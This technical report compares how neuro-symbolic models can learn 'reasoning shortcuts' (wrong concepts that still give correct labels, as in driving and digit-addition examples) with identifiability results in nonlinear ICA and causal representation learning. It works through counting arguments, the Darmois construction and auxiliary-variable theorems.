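# Identifiability of Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Learning Compared with Nonlinear ICA and Causal Representation Learning

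## What are the two fields trying to recover?

Neuro-symbolic learning combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. A network turns raw data, such as an image, into a small set of symbols, and the rules turn those symbols into a decision. Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older family of statistical methods for separating observed signals into the independent sources behind them. Nonlinear ICA lets the sources combine in complicated ways, and causal representation learning also lets them influence one another. This report treats the last two as one field because they share much of their mathematics. Both fields try to recover hidden variables from data that depend on them, and in both, a model can fit the data perfectly and still get the hidden variables wrong.

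### Concepts, rules and labels

Neuro-symbolic researchers usually study a predictor with two stages. In the first, a neural network called the concept extractor takes an input x, such as a dashcam image, and assigns probabilities to concepts. A concept is a discrete property of the input that people have a name for, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". The second stage, the inference layer β, computes a label y from the concepts by applying a knowledge base, a set of logical rules that the designer normally writes in advance.

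Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, work through a simplified driving task with three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The knowledge base holds one rule, that the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor looks at an image and gives red light a probability of 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2. If it treats the concepts as independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the inference layer outputs "stop" with probability 0.92. The general formula is a sum over all combinations c of concept values:

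p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Systems differ in how they compute labels. DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language that includes neural networks, uses the sum above. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and other systems use the rules only during training. But when the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts, the label that complies with the rules is the one ordinary logic gives, so for most purposes β can be treated as a function from concept combinations to labels.

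Training usually uses only inputs and labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. The word "pedestrian" appears only in the rules, so the network has to learn what the word refers to from the stop and go labels.

The extractor can easily learn the wrong concepts. Suppose it reports a red light whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops for both and drives on otherwise, so every label is correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and points out that the error can persist even when the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. The paper then places the same extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The extractor reports a pedestrian in the road as a red light,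 so the ambulance doesn't stop.

There is evidence of the same failure on real footage. In the same paper, DeepProbLog was trained, using labels alone, on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes with 21 binary concepts. The model reached an F1 score (which balances missed detections against false ones, here out of 100) of 71.4 on the driving actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. The confusion matrices suggest that, for certain actions, the model mapped every true combination of concepts to the same learned combination, so the low concept score may not just reflect a weak network.

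*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an even starker example. A network receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only supervision is that its readings of the first two must add up to its reading of the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. Marra and colleagues describe this as, in essence, an identifiability issue, the term researchers in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning would use.

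### Where the data come from

Saying precisely what went wrong requires a definition of the right answer. The literature on these failures provides one by describing how the data are generated. Each scene has true concepts g = (g₁, …, g_k). The concepts produce the input x, together with stylistic details that don't affect the label, such as the weather or the handwriting. The concepts also determine the label through the true inference layer, y = β\*(g). The learner receives the pairs (x, y) but not g.

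This picture usually comes with two simplifying assumptions: the input determines the concepts unambiguously, so a good enough extractor could recover g from the image, and each combination of concepts has exactly one correct label. Both assumptions hold for digit addition and the simplified driving task, and they make the problem easier than it would be on a foggy street. If a model learns the wrong concepts under these conditions, ambiguous inputs or labels are not the cause.

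One can summarise a trained extractor by how it maps true concepts to learned ones, without referring to the pixels. Averaging the extractor's output over all inputs whose true concepts are g gives α(g), where α is the remapping that the extractor induces. In the simplest case, each combination of true concepts always maps to one combination of learned concepts, so α is a lookup table. A correct extractor induces the identity, α(g) = g.

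A reasoning shortcut is a remapping other than the identity that still gives every training label correctly:

β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the support,

where the support is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. The driving task has several. With the green light left out, and each pair giving red light first and pedestrian second, two of them look like this:

| True concepts | Correct label | Identity | Collapse | Swap |
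|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The "collapse" column is the extractor from the ambulance story. It maps three different situations to one, so no later processing of its concepts can tell them apart. The "swap" column keeps all four situations distinct but exchanges the two names. An ambulance using it would drive at pedestrians and wait needlessly at red lights with no pedestrians. Both columns pass the training test because "red light or pedestrian" is symmetric in its two terms.

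A shortcut can be probabilistic, rather than always assigning the same predicted concepts to the same true concepts. For example, when shown a pedestrian, an extractor could assign probability one half to "red light only" and one half to "pedestrian only". The model would still predict "stop" with certainty, because both imply "stop".

Shortcuts can also arise when the rule is not so obviously symmetric. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives an example with handwritten digits. The training set contains an image of 0 and an image of 1 with the sum 1, and an image of 0 and an image of 2 with the sum 2. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets both sums right (1 + 0 and 1 + 1). More digit pairs in the training set would help here, whereas more examples would not help in the driving task. There are theorems for counting the shortcuts that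 a given rule and support allow, and for determining when the identity is the only remapping left.

### Hidden factors and an unknown mixing function

In nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, the learner starts without rules, and usually without labels. A mixing function f turns a vector of hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_n) into an observation x = f(z). The learner knows neither z nor f, and has to invert f from samples of x. The classic example is a room where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a blend of the voices. The voices are the factors, and the room's acoustics are the mixing function.

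In linear ICA, the mixing function is an invertible matrix and the factors are statistically independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) reviews the result that these factors can be recovered up to their order and scale, provided that at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Images do not arise from their contents by matrix multiplication, so nonlinear ICA lets the mixing function f be any smooth invertible function. This removes the guarantee, because infinitely many choices of hidden factors produce exactly the same distribution of data. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) gives this as the reason nonlinear ICA needs extra constraints.

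Causal representation learning also drops the assumption that the factors are independent. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version. Each factor is a function of its causes among the other factors and its own noise, the causal links form a graph without cycles, and an unknown mixing function turns the factors into the observation. The goal is to recover the factors and, often, the graph.

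Researchers in both areas have found ways to restore identifiability using side information. In nonlinear ICA, this is often an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity that shifts the distribution of the factors. In causal representation learning, it is often data from interventions, which change how one factor is generated but not how the others are. The knowledge base in neuro-symbolic learning is also side information about hidden quantities, which makes the comparison tempting.

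### Identifiability

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data can determine, regardless of how a model is trained. The hidden factors are identifiable, up to some stated ambiguity, if any two models in the class under study that imply the same distribution of observable data also agree about the factors, up to that ambiguity. If a network misses pedestrians because it saw only a few of them, it has an estimation problem that more images will fix. More images of the same kind will not fix an identifiability problem, such as when a network assigns pedestrians to the concept "red light" but still predicts every label correctly.

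Two models can fit the data equally well and still disagree about the hidden part, because fit depends on the hidden part only through something observable. In neuro-symbolic learning, the observable is the label. The likelihood depends only on the composition of the extractor and the inference layer, so any two extractors that lead to the same labels have the same likelihood on any data set, however large. In ICA, the observable is the distribution of x, and a small example shows how much the hidden part can vary without changing that distribution.

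Imagine pictures of a disc with two hidden factors, its horizontal position z₁ and its brightness z₂. Let both be independent and Gaussian, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

This is a rotation of the plane combined with a reflection, and it turns a pair of independent standard Gaussians into another such pair. A rival model can have u₁ and u₂ as its hidden factors and a mixing function that first undoes this transformation and then draws the disc as before. This model gives every picture the same probability as the true model does. But changing u₁ alone changes both the disc's position and its brightness, so the rival's factors are neither position nor brightness.

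Linear ICA excludes this case with the condition about Gaussians, but no such condition can help in nonlinear ICA. Whatever continuous distributions the factors have, one can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians together, and then reverse the transformations. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a mixture of the old factors.

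### ICA equivalence

Some differences between the learned and true factors are harmless, and the field's standard for which to tolerate is ICA-equivalence. Two sets of factors are ICA-equivalent if reordering one set and applying a separate invertible function to each factor gives the other. In symbols, the learned factors ẑ and the true factors z satisfy ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)) for some permutation π and invertible functions ψⱼ. Li and colleagues also describe a weaker standard that requires only whole blocks of factors to match, which they consider often more realistic.

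For the disc, suppose a model learns ẑ₁ = z₂³ and ẑ₂ = −z₁. The coordinates are swapped, the brightness scale is distorted, and left and right are reversed. This is still ICA-equivalent to the truth, because ẑ₁ contains all the information about brightness and none about position, and the reverse holds for ẑ₂. Someone can then name the coordinates correctly by inspecting a few pictures. The rotated pair (u₁, u₂) is not equivalent, because each of its coordinates depends on both factors, even though z₁ and z₂ can be computed from the pair.

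In the driving table, the collapse fails this standard because no invertible function maps different values to the same value. The swap passes because it only reorders two concepts. In ICA that would count as full success, but a neuro-symbolic predictor that swaps pedestrians and red lights has a dangerous reasoning shortcut. The two definitions disagree because a knowledge base refers to its concepts by name, while hidden factors in ICA have no names until someone supplies them.

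### How far the comparison has gone

The formal theory of reasoning shortcuts drew on identifiability research from the start. In their 2023 workshop paper, Marconato, Teso and Passerini said that work on identifiability in representation learning had motivated their assumptions of hidden concepts, an invertible function that generates the input, and a second function that generates the label. In a longer paper that year, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues noted that two of their remedies for shortcuts, training on several tasks at once and supervising some of the hidden variables, also help to identify factors in representation learning. They expected logical knowledge, in turn, to provide a new way to make representations identifiable.

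In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that learn the inference layer along with the concepts, so the concepts have no names in advance. A model succeeds if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and relabelling (ICA equivalence) and its inference layer undoes those changes before applying the true rules. They want each learned concept to match a single true one so that a user can work out exactly which is which, and they note that this requirement links their models to work on identifiability in ICA and causal representation learning.

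In their overview, first released in October 2025 and last revised in August 2026, Marconato and colleagues expect many techniques that guarantee identification in ICA and causal representation learning to help against reasoning shortcuts too, but they write that the connection "has not been investigated". That is slightly too strong, since some of them had already based their model of how data are generated on that literature and defined success by the same kind of equivalence. The remark is fairer if applied only to theorems. So far, neuro-symbolic research has mostly borrowed definitions, and the papers above do not prove that a knowledge base can replace an auxiliary variable or an intervention.

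## When does a knowledge base fix what its concepts mean?

Neuro-symbolic researchers have theorems about when labels and rules together determine the concepts, and a way to count the alternatives when they don't. These results apply to an idealised learner with unlimited data.

### The assumptions

The first two assumptions are that the input determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts has one correct label. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues add a third, completeness, which requires the concepts to capture everything in the input that matters for the label. Someone who knew the true concepts would then learn nothing more about the label by looking at the input.

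Without completeness, training can favor the wrong concepts. Suppose the drivers who produced the labels also stopped for fallen trees, but the knowledge base has no concept for a tree. At a fallen tree, an extractor that correctly reports no red light and no pedestrian leads to the prediction "go", which is the wrong label. An extractor that reports a red light whenever there is a tree gets the label right, so training would favor it. Under completeness, the correct extractor always fits the data as well as any other, and the remaining question is whether other extractors fit equally well.

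The theory also assumes that the designer has written down the true rules. The model's inference layer β then matches the true one, β\*, whenever the extractor assigns all probability to a single combination of concepts. Most of the results also allow the extractor to be any function from inputs to probabilities over concept combinations, but real networks are less flexible, which matters a great deal for digit addition below.

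### Likelihood depends only on the labels

Training adjusts the extractor to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels. In an appendix to their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues split the average log-likelihood into two parts:

E[log p(y | x)] = −E[KL(p\*(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))] − E[H(p\*(y | x))]

Here p\* is the true distribution of labels and p is the model's. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the true labels are, and no choice of model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures the gap between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. A model therefore reaches maximum likelihood exactly when its label predictions match the true ones on essentially every input:

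β(f(x)) = β\*(f\*(x))

where f is the learned extractor and f\* the true one. If every image has one correct label, the entropy is zero and the condition says that the model must give the correct label probability 1.

If β\* gives the same label to two combinations of concepts, c and c′, an extractor that outputs c′ wherever the true concepts are c fits the labels as well as the correct extractor. Rules that give several combinations the same label are called non-injective. Under such rules, the labels don't determine a unique extractor if the extractor is unrestricted.

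Most useful rules are non-injective. The driving task with three yes-or-no concepts has eight combinations but only two labels, so some combinations must share a label. The overview gives y = 2c₁ + c₂ as an exception, because each of the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 comes from exactly one pair of values for the two yes-or-no concepts. But such a label encodes both concepts, so collecting it amounts to annotating them.

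### Counting the remappings

The same 2023 paper measures the ambiguity by counting remappings. A remapping α that is a lookup table corresponds to exactly one extractor on the inputs that occur, because an average of probability distributions can be certain of something only if every distribution in the average is certain of it. Counting extractors therefore reduces to counting lookup tables, and the number of deterministic shortcuts is

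Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β\*(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the support} − 1

The set A contains every lookup table the extractor can produce. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the identity. All systems that implement the rules faithfully have the same deterministic shortcuts because their inference layers agree on definite combinations, so switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks would not remove any of them.

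If the extractor is unrestricted and the training data include every combination, the sum becomes a product. When M combinations share a label, each can map to any of the M without changing the label, so there are M^M ways to map the group. Multiplying these factors over all labels gives the total number of remappings. In the driving task without the green light, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 remappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. Predicting the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings. For the choice between moving forward and stopping in BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues find groups of 1, 7 and 280 combinations, which give 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, or about 10⁶⁹¹, remappings.

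Gaps in the training data increase the count further, because an unrestricted extractor can map a combination that never occurs in training to any combination, including one with the wrong label.

Marconato and colleagues had already given the product formula in their 2023 workshop paper, and concluded from it that the true concepts are recoverable only if each label comes from a single combination. This condition is correct for unrestricted extractors, but digit addition shows that it is too strict for restricted ones.

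### Extractors that hedge

The count covers only lookup tables, but an extractor can also spread its probability over several combinations. With a badly chosen inference layer, a task that has no deterministic shortcut can still have a probabilistic one. For example, if the layer adds up the average values of the digits it receives, an extractor could respond to every 3 with probability one half on 2 and one half on 4. The average is 3, so every sum comes out right even though the extractor gives the correct digit no probability.

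Bortolotti and colleagues exclude such layers with a condition they call extremality. Take two combinations c and c′ for which the inference layer predicts different labels, and mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ, where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the form that the overview uses, extremality requires

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y)

The layer must be less confident about the mixture than about the more confident of its two components, so hedging between labels never helps. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition. If its extractor splits its probability between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), the model splits its probability between the sums 1 and 2, and neither sum reaches probability 1.

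Under the identifiability theorem, every model with maximum likelihood has the identity as its remapping if the assumptions and extremality hold and there are no deterministic shortcuts. To see why for DeepProbLog, suppose a best-fitting extractor spreads its probability over several combinations for some g. The correct label must still get probability 1, so each of those combinations must imply that label. We can then build a lookup table by picking, for each g, one of the combinations the extractor gives positive probability, choosing a wrong one wherever there is one. This table gets every training label right, so unless the extractor was already correct, the table is a deterministic shortcut, which contradicts the assumption that there are none.

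When the count is above zero, the probabilistic shortcuts depend on the architecture, but the deterministic ones do not. For example, the even split between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" in the driving task is a shortcut under probabilistic logic. It is not optimal for Logic Tensor Networks, which by default compute "a or b" as a + b − ab. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is below the maximum of 1.

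The theorem also assumes that each combination of concepts has one correct label. If the rules permit several labels for the same combination, the best-fitting extractor may be a mixture of remappings that each fit badly on their own, and counting lookup tables would miss that mixture.

### Digit addition

In the standard digit-addition task, the input is two images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and the label is their sum. There are 100 pairs of digits and only 19 sums, so the rule is far from injective.

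An extractor that looks at both images together and outputs a pair of digits can map each pair to any pair with the same sum. A sum y from 0 to 9 comes from y + 1 pairs, and a larger sum comes from 19 − y pairs. If a sum comes from M pairs, there are M^M ways to map them. The sum 1, for instance, comes from (0, 1) and (1, 0), and each can map to either, which makes 2² = 4 possibilities. Multiplying M^M over all 19 sums gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ remappings. The extractor can label the same digit differently depending on the other image. For example, it could label a 7 as 2 when the other image shows a 3 (labeled 8), and as 5 when the other image shows a 1 (labeled 3).

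Now give each image its own reader, a for the first and b for the second, so that neither has access to the other's image. The following algebra is elementary and does not come from the papers above. If the training data include all pairs, then for every i and j from 0 to 9

a(i) + b(j) = i + j, and therefore a(i) − i = j − b(j).

The left side of the second equation depends only on i and the right side only on j, so both must equal some constant c. This gives a(i) = i + c and b(j) = j − c. If c were not zero, one reader would be too high and the other too low by the same amount, and no further training pair could rule this out because the errors cancel in every sum. But the readers can only output digits from 0 to 9. Since a(0) = c, the constant cannot be negative, and since a(9) = 9 + c, it cannot be positive. So c = 0, and both readers are correct.

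The argument relies on digits at the ends of the scale. If the images showed only digits from 1 to 8, but the readers could still output any digit from 0 to 9, c could also be 1 or −1, giving two shortcuts on the digits that occur.

In practice, designers often use the same network for both images. Marconato and colleagues point out in the longer 2023 paper that a shared reader r is easier to identify. Two images of the same digit d give r(d) + r(d) = 2d, so r(d) = d. Ten kinds of pair, one for each digit, are therefore enough to determine r for all ten digits.

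The experiments in that paper agree with the theory. Marconato and colleagues trained models on all 100 digit pairs until each method had produced 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the extractor processed both images together, shortcuts appeared in 97% of DeepProbLog models, 83% of models trained with the Semantic Loss (a penalty for breaking the rules), and every Logic Tensor Network. No model had shortcuts when the extractor had to process the digits separately.

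The first set of results also shows that the count is a poor predictor of how likely a model is to learn a shortcut. If training picked an optimal remapping at random, it would find the correct one about once in 10⁷⁸ attempts, but a few of these models found it.

### When some pairs are missing

Keep the single shared reader, but train it only on pairs of one even and one odd digit. This example is also worked out from scratch. For every even e and odd o,

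r(e) + r(o) = e + o,

and the same rearrangement gives r(e) = e + c and r(o) = o − c. The even digits run from 0 to 8, so c can be 0 or 1 without leaving the scale. The odd digits run from 1 to 9 and allow both values too. Taking c = 1 gives the only shortcut, which swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and 8 with 9.

This reader gets every training sum right because each training pair has one even and one odd digit, and it reads even digits one too high and odd digits one too low. Given a 2 and a 4, it reads 3 and 5 and answers 8. Adding any one combination of two even digits or two odd digits to the training set would eliminate the shortcut, but adding any number of even–odd pairs would not.

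To see which training sets have this problem, we can draw the ten digits as points and join two points whenever that pair occurs in training. The shared reader's errors on two joined digits must cancel, so each is the opposite of the other. If some path leads from a digit back to itself in an odd number of steps, that digit's error must equal its own opposite, so it is zero, and every digit connected to it must also be read correctly. A pair of equal digits gives such a path, with one step. If there is no such path, the whole connected group keeps one free number, like c above, which only the limits of the scale can fix. This happens when every training pair has one even and one odd digit, because every path back to the same digit then has an even number of steps.

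MNIST-EvenOdd, a dataset in the longer 2023 paper, has the same weakness, although it pairs even digits with even ones and odd digits with odd ones. It uses 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The even digits form the chain 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd digits form the chain 5–1–9–3–7, so one number in each group remains free. The paper reports seven solutions for each group, but solving its equations gives six, so there are 36 remappings, 35 of them shortcuts.

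Models trained on this dataset learned shortcuts even though they read each digit separately. Logic Tensor Networks reached an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100 on the sums but 0.3 on the digits, and models with the Semantic Loss scored 99.3 and 0.2. The models therefore misread nearly every digit, and they must have done so consistently, because the sums were right.

### Rules, support, loss and extractor

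Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the support, the training loss, and the class of extractors the model can learn. The loss determines which condition a remapping must meet, and the other three appear directly in the counting formula. The digit task shows how much each one matters.

| Rule | Training pairs | Extractor | Loss | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All | One shared reader | Likelihood | 0 |
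| Parity of the sum | All | One shared reader | Likelihood | 19,531,249 |
| Sum | Even with odd | One shared reader | Likelihood | 1 |
| Sum | All | Both images together | Likelihood | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Sum | All | Both images together | Likelihood and reconstruction | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |

The second row changes only the rule, so that the label is now whether the sum is odd or even. A shared reader now passes if it preserves every digit's parity or reverses every digit's parity. In either case, each of the ten digits can be read as any of five digits, so 2 × 5¹⁰ remappings pass. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on both tasks with the correct rules built in. It predicted the labels almost perfectly on both, but its F1 score on the digits (here out of 1) fell from 0.99 with sums to 0.43 with parity.

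The last row adds a reconstruction loss, which trains the model to rebuild the image from its learned concepts and extra variables for style. If the model keeps concepts and style apart, two different true combinations can no longer map to the same learned one, because the learned concepts would not determine which image to rebuild. The factor for a label with M combinations drops from M^M to M! (M factorial). This eliminates every collapse, but remappings that only exchange concepts, such as the even–odd shortcut, would remain.

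Restricting the extractor makes the largest difference in the table, but the effect depends on how it is restricted. Suppose the even–odd training set contains each pair in both orders. Two separate readers then have three shortcuts instead of one, because the digits split into two groups, each with its own free number. With the parity of three bits, three separate readers can get every label right if two of them swap 0 and 1. A single shared reader that swaps 0 and 1 gets the labels wrong with three bits, but right with two.

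Extracting each concept separately also requires an input that comes in separate parts. Digit addition meets this requirement because each digit has its own image. In a street scene, the pedestrian and red-light detectors receive the same pixels, so the architecture doesn't prevent the pedestrian concept from responding to red lights, or the red-light concept from responding to pedestrians.

Designers can check a task before training if they know the rules and which combinations the data contain. Listing the lookup tables by hand is infeasible because their number grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. A tool called countrss translates the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. Marconato and colleagues also describe a procedure by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether the intended mapping is the only solution, without counting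 the others. However, countrss assumes that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. It therefore leaves out the shortcuts of an extractor that can mix concepts freely, which are by far the most numerous in the table.

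## What does an auxiliary variable add in nonlinear ICA?

With finitely many concepts, one can in principle list every wrong remapping. The hidden factors in nonlinear ICA are continuous, and if a learner knows only that they are independent, infinitely many wrong answers remain possible. An auxiliary variable, such as the time of each measurement, can rule out almost all of these answers if it changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways.

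### Why independence is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and they constructed whole families of them. Their journal paper of 1999 became the standard reference for this result. The underlying construction is older. The statistician Georges Darmois gave it in 1952, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review it for two observed variables x₁ and x₂. It has four steps:

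1. Take x₁ itself as the first "hidden factor".
2. Replace x₂ with its rank among all cases that have the same x₁. In symbols, g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).
3. Whatever the value of x₁, this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its distribution doesn't depend on x₁, so the two are independent.
4. Stretch or squeeze each variable separately to give it any distribution the model requires.

Suppose x₁ is a child's height and x₂ is the child's weight. The two are strongly related, but a child's weight percentile among children of the same height is independent of height. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian with unit variances and correlation ρ, the construction gives (x₂ − ρx₁)/√(1 − ρ²), which is the rescaled residual from a linear regression of x₂ on x₁.

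The first step can start from any reasonable function of the data instead of x₁. For the pictures of a disc with hidden position and brightness, it could start from position plus the square of brightness, and the construction would produce a second variable independent of that sum. With more variables, the procedure is repeated so that each new variable is independent of all the earlier ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restates the 1999 theorem in this general form. Any random vector can be transformed into independent standard Gaussians, the first of which is a rescaled version of the vector's first entry. Applied to the data, this would make any single pixel a legitimate hidden factor, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues call absurd.

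Because of the fourth step, non-Gaussian distributions don't help here as they do in linear ICA, where the rival solutions are only rotations once the data have been rescaled. The proof for the linear case in the review by Hyvärinen and colleagues uses the curvature of each factor's log density. For a Gaussian, the curvature is the same everywhere, so it can't distinguish one direction from another. For other distributions, it varies from point to point, which rules out every rotation that mixes factors. An auxiliary variable can make the curvature vary even for Gaussian factors.

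### A second environment exposes the rotation

As before, let the disc's position z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with the 45-degree rotation r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 as the rival factors. Now suppose that the pictures come from two days, that each picture carries its date, and that on the second day the position has variance 4 while the brightness still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated pair is

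Cov(r₁, r₂) = (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

Each rotated factor now has variance 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Requiring independence on each day therefore excludes the rotated factors, which are independent only on the first day, but allows the true factors, which are independent on both. The same holds for any rotation that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, because rotating by θ gives a covariance of size 1.5 |sin 2θ|. Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees only reorder the factors or flip their signs.

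Not every change between days has this effect:

| Second day | Variances of z₁ and z₂ | Covariance of r₁ and r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Position varies more | 4 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Both vary more, equally | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| Only the averages shift | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Two environments are enough to exclude rotations here, but nonlinear rival models are harder to exclude. Suppose the disc's size, z₃, is a third factor, and brightness and size both have variance 1 on both days. A rival model can then rotate brightness and size into each other by an angle that depends on the disc's position. At any given position, the two rotated factors are still independent standard Gaussians. All three of the rival model's factors are therefore independent on both days and have the same distributions as the true ones, even though two of them mix brightness and size.

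### Conditional independence and contrastive learning

The first general theorems of this kind used time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and train a neural network to tell which segment each observation came from. If the factors' distributions differ between segments, the network can classify optimally only by learning how they differ. In the theory, its last hidden layer then recovers certain functions of the factors, up to a linear mixing that linear ICA can undo. If only the variances change between segments, those functions are the squares of the factors, so the method cannot recover the factors' signs.

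Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replace the segment number with any observed variable u that makes the factors conditionally independent:

log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u)

Each factor may depend on u, but once u is known, no factor carries information about another. The factors can still be dependent in the pooled data. If position and brightness both vary more on some days than on others, their extreme values tend to occur together, even though the two factors are independent within each day.

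Candidates for u include time, the previous observation in a time series, the sound that accompanies an image, and the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also list class labels, though whether a label that follows from the factors meets the conditions is a separate question. The conditions rule out computing u from x. For example, if x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁, then z₁ = u − z₂, so the factors are completely dependent given u. A function of x also adds no information to the data, so if it could serve as u, that would contradict Darmois.

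Their learning method, generalised contrastive learning, trains a network to distinguish genuine pairs (x, u) from pairs in which the values of u have been shuffled. The network computes features h₁(x), …, hₙ(x) and bases its decision on a sum of terms ψⱼ(hⱼ(x), u), so each feature interacts with u separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this sum equals the log ratio of the two densities:

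Σⱼ ψⱼ(hⱼ(x), u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) − log p(z)

The unknown mixing function has dropped out because it stretches both densities by the same factor.

To see why the features match the factors, write each true factor as a function of the learned features, zᵢ = vᵢ(h), and differentiate the equation with respect to two different features, hⱼ and hₖ. The left side vanishes because each of its terms contains only one feature. What remains is

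Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ + qᵢ′ · ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ] = a term without u

Here qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of qᵢ with respect to the factor. They change with u, while the derivatives of v do not. Subtracting the equation for one reference value u₀ from the equations for 2n other values removes the right side. For each pair of features, this leaves 2n linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the matrix of differences in (qᵢ′, qᵢ″) has full rank, every unknown must be zero. In particular, ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ = 0, so no true factor can depend on two features at once. The features are then ICA-equivalent to the factors.

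Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call the full-rank requirement the assumption of variability, and later papers usually call it sufficient variability. It requires 2n + 1 values of u at every point of the factor space. They consider the theorem's other assumptions weak or natural, except that the learned features must be invertible, which they hope is needed only for the proof. In simulations with five factors and about 65,000 data points, they did not enforce invertibility, and the method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning.

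### How much the auxiliary variable must vary

Khemakhem and colleagues put the same idea into a variational autoencoder, a model with one network that infers hidden factors from data and another that generates data from the factors. In a standard variational autoencoder the factors have a fixed distribution, often a standard Gaussian, so the rotation problem is built in. In the identifiable version, the distribution of each factor depends on u:

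p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) λᵢₖ(u)]

The functions T, called sufficient statistics, are the aspects of a factor that u can affect, and the parameters λ determine how strongly u affects them. A Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2 statistics, z and z², with parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

Sufficient variability now means that a matrix L is invertible. Its columns are the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀) and so on, where λ(u) lists all nk parameters at u, u₀ is a reference value, and the other nk values of u each give one column. The condition therefore requires nk + 1 values of u. For Gaussian factors, that is 2n + 1 values if the mean and variance both vary and n + 1 if only the variance varies, so ten factors would need 21 or 11 values respectively.

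If only the variances of position and brightness change, three days are enough, provided the two variances change in different ways. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) give the columns (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8), so L is invertible. If the third day had variances (9, 1) instead, the columns would be (3/8, 0) and (4/9, 0), and L would be singular because the variance of brightness never changes. Adding more days on which only the variance of position changes wouldn't help. But if the parameters are drawn independently at random from a continuous range, L is invertible with probability 1.

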